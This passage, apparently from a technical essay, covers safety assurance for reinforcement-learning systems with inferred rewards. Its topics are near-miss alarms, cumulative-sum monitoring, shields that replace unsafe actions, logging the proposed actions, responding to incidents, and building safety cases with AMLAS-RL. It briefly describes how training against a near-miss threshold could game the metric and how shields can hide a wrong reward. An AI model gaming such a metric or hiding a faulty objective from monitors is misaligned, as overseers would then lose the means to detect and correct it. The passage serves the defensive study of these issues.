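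A 3% chance of a false alarm is tolerable in a single test but not in one repeated all year. A fleet making 10 million trips a year would complete about 14,000 batches of 700 trips, and the sound policy would set off nearly 500 false alarms. Raising the batch size to 2,000 trips and setting the alarm at nine or more near misses would reduce this to about one a year. Each batch would take the fleet under two hours, and the alarm would still catch the faulty policy in 99.8% of batches.

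A smaller fault needs a different calculation. Suppose a pilot makes 700 trips a day and a fault raises the near-miss rate to 0.3%, or 2.1 a day. The alarm at three or more would probably fire within a few days, but the sound policy would also set it off about once a month. The cumulative-sum method, one of the eight that Mittag and colleagues tested, adds up small excesses over time. If $e_t$ is the number of near misses on day $t$, $\nu$ the expected number and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation, the running total is

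$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

With $\nu = k = 0.7$, the total rises by an average of 0.7 a day under the fault and passes 5 in about a week. Under the sound policy, it keeps falling back to zero and would pass 5 less than once a year. The method is suited to detecting a wrong reward because the error persists, but it responds slowly to a single dangerous event.

The expected rate has to come from a policy or a group of drivers known to be acceptable. If the operator sets it from the first month after deployment, a vehicle that has taken the short route from the start will make a rate of 1% look normal, and the alarm will never go off. Comparing near misses only with those on other trips along the same road also hides the problem, because the vehicle's mistake was to choose that road. A better comparison is with careful drivers travelling between the same two places in similar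 weather and traffic.

This assumes that near misses track collisions. The example has 1,000 near misses for every collision under both policies, but real policies might have different ratios. A vehicle that follows closely but brakes well could have many near misses and few collisions. A vehicle that fails to detect cyclists could hit one without recording any near misses first, especially if the near-miss count comes from the same cameras.

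Operators can test whether collisions rise in proportion to near misses by comparing near misses with police crash records on many roads, preferably for human drivers as well as automated vehicles. If roads with ten times the near misses also have about ten times the collisions, the measure is useful. The comparison needs several years of records, because ten observed collisions are compatible with an expected number from about 5 to 18. As a further check, operators can use rare-event simulation to estimate the near-miss and collision rates for each driving policy. They can also use separate roadside cameras to find out whether the vehicles fail to record some near misses.

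Developers should repeat these checks if they start training the policy to avoid near misses. If a near miss is defined as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, training could produce a vehicle whose time to collision often drops to 1.6 seconds. The number of near misses would fall sharply, but the number of collisions might hardly change.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) pairs the ordinary policy with a backup policy trained only to avoid unsafe states. When the ordinary policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the probability is below a small budget for that step, $\epsilon_t$, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the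 backup policy chooses the action.

Their theorem guarantees that the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's own risk from every starting state is below $\epsilon$, the budgets for all the steps add up to no more than $\epsilon$, and the shield checks each action correctly. The guarantee holds for any ordinary policy, including one trained on a badly wrong reward.

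However, the stated limit seems slightly too low. Let $\epsilon$ be 1%, with budgets of 0.5% for each of two steps. At the first step, the proposed action is too risky, so the backup policy acts and has a 0.9% chance of an accident. At the second step, the shield accepts a proposal with a risk of 0.49%. All the conditions hold, but the total risk is about 1.4%. Adding the backup policy's initial risk to the sum of the budgets gives a limit of 1.9%, which does hold. An assessor can set smaller budgets to allow for this.

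The harder condition is that the shield must check each action correctly. If the developers know every transition probability, the shield can do this from the first step. If they estimate the probabilities from data, the guarantee holds only with high confidence, and only after the system has tried every action in every state often enough, including the dangerous actions, which nobody should try with a real car or patient. A version that learns the risks directly, without a model of the environment, is guaranteed to converge but may make mistakes before it does. All three versions assume that the danger from an unsafe action appears within a known number of steps.

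For complex inputs such as camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli use a neural network that learns to predict what will happen, so safety depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Their shield mostly met its safety targets in small environments but sometimes missed them in larger ones where exploring or estimating the risks was harder. With the neural network, it reduced safety violations in a submarine video game and in simulated navigation. They did not test it on real vehicles or in hospitals.

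A shield also protects only against the harms in its definition of "unsafe". If that definition includes hitting a person but not spilling food, the shield won't stop the robot from spilling food. In the two-route example, a shield with a limit of five collisions per million trips would block the short route only if it had a good estimate of that route's collision risk.

### Logging what the policy proposed

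A shield that blocks unsafe actions can hide the reward error that causes them. Suppose the vehicle proposes the short route every morning and the shield replaces it with the long one. Collisions and near misses stay at the sound policy's rates, and passengers see nothing wrong, but the reward still gives a collision a tenth of its true weight. If the vehicle moves to a city where the shield underestimates a road's risk, the error can cause collisions.

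On the road, DriveIRL's safety filter almost eliminated takeovers caused by a vehicle ahead. Anyone who looked only at the filtered drives would have thought that the planner itself had learned to keep its distance.

The operator should log each proposed action, the action the system carried out, the shield's risk estimate, and the inferred reward's score for both actions. A steady rate of replacements in one kind of situation suggests a persistent fault, while a sudden rise suggests that something has changed. If a filter removes options before the reward scores them, as in DriveIRL, the log should also record which option would have scored highest without the filter.

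The scores matter because training can make unsafe proposals disappear without correcting the reward. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a policy may get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high rewards. They prevent this by giving blocked actions a value of zero during training, where ordinary rewards are never negative. After this training, the vehicle might stop proposing the short route and the replacement rate would fall to zero, although the inferred reward would still be higher for that route.

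### Responding to an alarm

The operator should first prevent further harm by switching the system to a safer mode, chosen to suit the fault. Restricting vehicles to approved roads may be enough for a suspected routing error, but a vehicle with unreliable steering should stop somewhere safe. In a hospital, doctors should take over treatment decisions without abruptly stopping a drug that the patient depends on. Vehicles with the same software share the same reward, so an alarm from one may require restrictions on all of them.

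Before anyone installs an update, the operator should preserve the sensor data, proposals, executed actions, reward scores and overrides, together with exact copies of the reward, policy and shield. Without these, investigators may be unable to reproduce the event. The operator should also keep records from ordinary trips for comparison.

Next, investigators need to find out whether the reward, the policy or the environment has changed. Suppose near misses rise in a week when roadworks begin and the operator updates the software. Investigators can run the old software on the new road layout and the new software on the old layout. If near misses rise with both versions on the new layout, the roadworks are the likely cause. If they rise on both layouts with the new version, the update is the cause. Scoring the same trajectories with the old and new rewards then shows whether the update changed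 the reward. If the scores are identical but the vehicle's choices differ, the policy has changed.

An alarm sometimes fires even though nothing has changed. The reward may have been wrong since approval, and the fleet has only now made enough trips for the error to be detected. Investigators then have to go back to the original data, check the behavioural model, the options people had, the features and the labels, and look for tampering.

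Adding the new data and inferring the reward again immediately can make matters worse. Suppose a faulty camera overestimates the gap to the vehicle ahead, so the car follows too closely and drivers keep taking over. A reward fitted to those takeovers would make the car keep a larger measured gap. Once a mechanic repaired the camera, the car would stay too far back and other drivers would keep cutting in.

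Adding data from more trips by drivers who underestimate the risk would only reinforce the original mistake. The developers should infer the reward again only when they know the source of the error and have data or a behavioural model that corrects it. They need to repeat the tests on the new reward and policy, including a replay of the events that set off the alarm, before the system returns to normal operation.

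## Building and judging the assurance case

Reward checks, simulated tests and near-miss alarms each cover part of the risk, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify deploying the system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision as a structured argument, with evidence, that others can examine and try to refute. When the argument concerns harm, engineers usually call it a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the aerospace and automotive industries have since adopted them. Buyers of automated vehicles can expect to see more safety cases under the UN rules adopted in 2026.

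### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. In their notation, a claim is an assertion about the system, such as "the vehicle has fewer than one collision per million trips". Evidence is the factual basis for the claim, such as 3 million test trips without a collision. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it has to show that the test trips resemble ordinary trips and that nobody has changed the software since. A claim that developers assert without support is an assumption, and the safety case should label it as one.

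A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as eight collisions in the next 2 million trips. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the testers drove only on dry days, the test gives little reason to think the vehicle is safe in rain, though it may be. Developers can answer an undercutting defeater with better evidence, but a rebutting one usually requires them to change the system or the claim.

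In a short argument for the vehicle with two routes, the top claim is that the fleet causes fewer than one injury collision per million trips in one named city. On the figures used earlier, the long route causes 0.4 such collisions per million trips and the short route causes 5.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | The drivers knew both routes, and the labels are genuine | Interviews, and new labels for every comparison of the two routes | New labels differ from the old ones in 11 of 20 pairs |
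| Behavioural model | The drivers' beliefs about collision risk are right to within a factor of four | Drivers' estimates compared with crash records | Drivers put the risk at a tenth of its real value |
| Inferred reward | A collision counts for between 222,000 and 2,500,000 minutes | The fitted weight, direct questions about risk, and accident costs | The fitted weight is 100,000 |
| Policy | The vehicle accepts a detour of up to 9 minutes to avoid the riskier road | Simulated trips with a steadily longer detour | The vehicle switches to the riskier road at 0.9 minutes |
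| Monitors | An alarm would reveal a fleet taking the riskier road within a day | A trial of the alarm on recorded trips | The operator set the expected near-miss rate from the faulty fleet's own first month |

The top claim is about injuries because a claim about the reward, such as "the inferred reward is 98.9% accurate", could be true of a vehicle that hurts people. The first four claims in the table together support the top claim, and the monitors limit how long it can be false before anyone notices. The argument also needs a claim that the vehicle's brakes, sensors and forecasts are good enough, since a car with a perfect reward and poor brakes could still exceed the limit. Six injury collisions in the first 2 million trips would rebut the top claim directly, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have that many less than 2% of the time.

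Supporting claims can also fail together. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of the five claims in the table should be about 77% confident that all five hold ($0.95^5$) if the doubts are unrelated. If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. If drivers underestimate the risk tenfold, the claims about the behavioural model, the reward and the policy would all fail, so counting them as three separate safeguards would overstate the protection. Bloomfield and colleagues describe methods for combining confidence in this way as a research topic, and in many cases expect a qualitative judgement instead.

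### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component, with each stage of development producing its own part of the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

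The first stage defines the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements. In at least 60% of missions, the vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out. It must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, because a hazard study found that longer exposure could put the cargo at substantial risk. It may collide with the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions, because recovering a damaged vehicle puts people at risk.

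In the second stage, engineers translate these requirements into a form they can build and test. A policy's safety depends more on sequences of actions than on any single one, so the requirements for a policy that fully controls a vehicle are much the same as those for the vehicle. In this case, the vehicle's requirements carried over to the policy unchanged. The engineers also noted that the limits on unsafe zones and collisions compete with reaching the goal.

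AMLAS next specifies data sets, but a reinforcement learner generates much of its own data by acting. The third stage of AMLAS-RL therefore produces three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, who might otherwise tune the vehicle to the tests.

In the fourth stage, the developers write the reward, train the policy and run the internal tests. The verification team runs its own tests in the fifth stage. In the example, it ran 500 missions with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 missions to build a Markov model, a simplified map of the vehicle's situations and the probabilities of moving between them, and calculated the results from the model.

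| Test | Missions | Reached the goal | Mean steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | – | At least 60% | At most 20 in any mission | At most 10% |
| Internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Markov model | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle generally met its requirements but failed the first two when it started near the obstacle. They recommended returning to the third stage to revise the plans. The vehicle therefore never reached the sixth stage, in which engineers test the trained policy inside the complete delivery system and log the sequences of states that lead to failures. Such a log might show, for example, that the vehicle had learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger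 the cargo even if it earned a high reward.

### What the vehicle's results establish

The results are weaker than they appear in the table, because the second requirement limits every mission but the tests report only a mean. If four missions in five spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spent about 58, almost three times the limit of 20, the mean would still be close to the reported 15.51. Nearly three-quarters of missions could exceed the limit without raising the mean above that figure. The Markov model also calculates an average, so it doesn't show how many missions exceed the limit. The verification team needs to report the share of missions that exceed it. The limit probably also needs a permitted failure rate, since no finite test can show that a vehicle will never break it.

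The first requirement is also unproven. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would reach 60% in about one in five 500-mission tests. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 60%, the team would need to observe a 60.8% success rate over about 10,000 missions. The failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, since a vehicle with a true rate of 60% would score 57.6% or lower in roughly a quarter of such tests. The mean of 23.48 steps is clearer evidence of trouble, because the mean can exceed 20 only if at least one mission broke the 20-step limit.

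The general results support a collision rate below 10%. The 19 collisions in 250 missions near the obstacle are weaker evidence, because a vehicle with a true rate of 10% would have 19 or fewer about one time in eight. In both verification tests, about a third of missions ended with neither a collision nor a success, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Whether that is dangerous depends on where the vehicle stops, which none of the three requirements covers.

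### Errors that an independent reviewer could catch

The reward for the example is hand-written. Imrie and colleagues print it as

$$R_t = r_t - c_t, \qquad r_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t)\,\beta$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal, $\beta$ is a factor that scales the progress made, and $c_t$ is meant to penalise danger. They give $c_t$ as $-0.1$ in an unsafe zone and $-10$ in a collision. A vehicle that hits the obstacle without getting any closer to the goal therefore earns $0 - (-10) = +10$. Subtracting a negative penalty turns it into a bonus.

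Under the printed formula, a vehicle could earn a reward of 50, before discounting, by waiting in an unsafe zone for all 500 steps of a training episode. But the trained vehicle spent only about 16 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.56% of internal tests, and successes rose much faster than collisions during training. Weak training could explain why the vehicle missed the bonus, but would hardly explain why it learned to reach the goal. The sign was probably correct in the code and wrong only in the paper. A reviewer could confirm this by passing one collision through the code that ran.

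Another formula has a similar slip. The Markov model labels a collision as state 2 and arrival at the goal as state 3, but the requirements swap them. As printed, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions and arrival in no more than 10%. One of the internal results, a collision rate of 7.56% over 1,000 missions, also needs explaining because it implies 75.6 collisions, which is not a whole number.

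None of this shows that the vehicle was trained or tested wrongly. But a safety case consists of documents, and another team might copy the printed reward into a new vehicle. The paper has five authors, but people who know what a formula is supposed to mean easily overlook mistakes in how it is written. Someone who did not write the formula can catch the mistake by using the ranking check described earlier to compare a crash with a vehicle standing still.

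With the sign corrected, the penalty is 10 for a collision and 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone, so one collision counts as much as 100 steps in the zones. Ignoring the progress lost in a collision, the reward would favor adding up to 20 percentage points of collision risk to avoid 20 such steps, even though the third requirement allows a collision rate of only 10%. This trade-off may seldom arise, but the safety case should explain why the developers chose these penalties.

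### Evidence about the inference

The AMLAS-RL example had no human data or behavioural model because someone wrote the reward down. A developer who uses an inferred reward has to extend the argument to cover both. Applying the four properties that AMLAS requires of data may not be enough. Those properties are relevance (the data match the conditions in which the system will operate), accuracy (the labels are correct), balance (there are enough examples of each kind) and completeness (the data cover the whole range of conditions).

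Data from the drivers who underestimate collision risk tenfold could have all four properties. The records could come from the right city, describe every journey correctly, include plenty of trips on both roads and cover every season. The program would still infer a collision weight of 100,000, because it misinterprets the data. The assurance case therefore needs a separate claim about the behavioural model. This claim fits naturally into AMLAS, which already requires developers to justify that the requirements they give the learning program are a valid translation of the system's safety requirements. An inferred reward is a translation of people's wishes and needs the same justification.

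Learning the reward from people also changes the order of work. In AMLAS-RL, developers design the reward in the fourth stage, after they have planned the training. When the reward comes from people, its data requirements have to be ready before anyone records a demonstration or asks for a label. The acceptable range for the collision weight belongs with the safety requirements in the second stage, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The verification team needs to ask people other than the original drivers about risk, and needs crash records that the developers did not use. Withholding part of the original data for the team isn't sufficient, because it comes from the same drivers.

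An earlier argument for reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) supports its top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, with four others: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it cannot adapt, and that state is itself safe. The paper calls for leading indicators, warning signs that appear before an accident, to trigger these changes. It leaves the evidence for all four claims to later work.

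They also stress that developers must choose rewards and costs to suit the system's objectives and safety limits, and ask whose values a system should follow. But in their diagram, the values of users and other affected people are part of the context in which the claims apply, and nobody has to argue for context as they would for a claim. For a system with an inferred reward, that would leave the most doubtful part of the case without a supporting argument.

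The table compares what the three methods ask of developers.

| Method | Objectives | Testing | Monitoring | The reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Performance and robustness requirements derived from system hazards | Internal tests, then independent verification, with formal proof where practical | Performance in use, and changes in the surroundings or the organisation | No specific requirement |
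| AMLAS-RL | Requirements on behaviour over whole sequences of actions | Internal tests, then an independent plan that targets unsafe situations | Logged sequences of states that lead to failures | A record of the chosen reward, and tests for reward hacking |
| The 2018 argument | Safe operation, safe adaptation and a safe way to stop | Left to later work | Early warnings that trigger a change or a safe stop | A choice that suits the system's aims and limits |

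None of them calls for evidence that a reward inferred from people is correct. Practical applications have not provided it either. Paterson and colleagues describe how Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the sepsis system with a hand-written reward. The hardest part was defining unsafe treatment and working out how the system's recommendations could lead to it, which took clinicians, developers and safety engineers. Imrie and colleagues describe a safety case for a small autonomous vehicle made by Quanser, in which the team applied three of the AMLAS stages to a reinforcement-learning component that already existed. A safety case added after the component is built comes too late to influence how developers collect the human data.

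A developer may comply with a standard without supplying evidence about the inferred reward. Bloomfield and colleagues note that, for new technologies, regulators and standards bodies increasingly set high-level objectives and let the developer decide how to meet them. They give UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example. The developer can include evidence about an inferred reward under such a standard, but has to think of doing so. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS, which covers only the learned component, with guidance on the whole system, such as ISO 21448 for road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended function, which includes hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, such as a vehicle competently following a wrong reward. The more specialised ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including how to verify and validate learned components.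 Whatever standards the developer's file cites, a buyer should ask which document in it supports the collision weight.

### Confirmation bias

Developers usually write a safety case to obtain approval, and they may look harder for support than for faults. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that endorses a decision already made. They discuss several critics of safety cases for advanced general-purpose AI, including Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

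The criticism applies especially to inferred rewards, because so much evidence can appear to support them. For the vehicle in the two-route example, a developer could truthfully report 98.9% accuracy on held-out comparisons, almost identical rewards from three research teams, and 10,000 trips without a collision. All of this evidence is compatible with the wrong collision weight, so arranging it in a diagram under the heading "the reward is correct" would only make the mistake look better supported.

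Feakins and colleagues reply that this misuses the method. They think engineers should start the case when development begins and use it to identify hazards, reduce risks and record what remains. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not simply because test aircraft have not crashed. They object to cases written just before release whose main argument is that the developers found no problem.

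Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt about a case. One of their remedies is a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. They also presented parts of their templates at two workshops where outside experts tried to find defeaters. For the two-route vehicle, a counter-case would begin with the claim that the vehicle takes unnecessary risks to save time. Its writer would soon want to know how many minutes of delay the vehicle's reward sets equal to one collision. Someone collecting evidence of good driving would not need to ask this.

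Independent verification seems to have worked in the AMLAS-RL example. The vehicle passed its internal tests, and the problem appeared only when the verification plan placed the vehicle near the obstacle. But this is one paper's illustration, so it is weak evidence of how rival teams behave when a product launch depends on the outcome. Habli co-wrote AMLAS, the 2018 argument and the reply to the critics, so much of the defence of the method comes from people who helped develop it. Paterson and colleagues point to independent work by Borg and colleagues on an emergency braking system. They say they are still evaluating how well AMLAS produces a clear safety case, which is a separate question from whether a clear case prevents accidents.

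Repeated attempts can also let an inadequate system pass independent testing. AMLAS-RL sends a failed system back to an earlier stage, which is sensible if the developers fix the fault. But if they only retrain it and the true success rate stays at 58%, each attempt has about a one-in-five chance of passing a test of 500 missions, and the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is nearly one half. Developers should therefore report every attempt in the case, including the failures, and each new version should undergo tests they haven't seen. If they relax a requirement after a failure, they should report and explain the change in the case.

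A statement of uncertainty helps only if it could affect the decision. Suppose the developers estimate the collision weight at between 60,000 and 1,500,000 minutes, and report that the vehicle takes the riskier road if the weight is below 222,000. The buyer can then see that the evidence does not yet support deployment on those roads, which would not be clear from a statement like "Some uncertainty remains about passenger preferences."

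On balance, the criticism is a good reason to distrust a case that only its authors have examined, but abandoning the method would not remove the bias. A developer who presents only test results can be just as selective, and without an explicit argument it is harder to notice that nobody has checked the behavioural model. A buyer can also test the reviewers by having someone outside the development team prepare, before the review, a copy of the file with one serious error, such as a collision weight divided by ten and all the later results recalculated to match. If the reviewers approve that copy, their approval of the real file is weak evidence that it is sound.

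### Accepting the remaining risk

Some risk remains even when the assurance case is sound, and somebody has to accept it. British safety regulation requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. As Feakins and colleagues explain, the person responsible may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. At 10 million trips a year, the wrong collision weight causes about 46 extra injury collisions annually. Correcting it takes some interviews, a new training run and another round of tests, so the operator could not reasonably leave it uncorrected even if the fleet met every numerical limit.

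The decision also needs revisiting. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, whose developers had written an assurance case using AMLAS. Once the system was in use, a new hazard appeared. The system could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the image. This discovery led the team to reassess its original hazard analysis. For an inferred reward, similar reasons to reassess the case would include a change in the people whom the system affects, a new kind of road or treatment, and overrides that drivers or doctors explain in unexpected ways. The case should name the person who watches for these events and has the authority to suspend the system.
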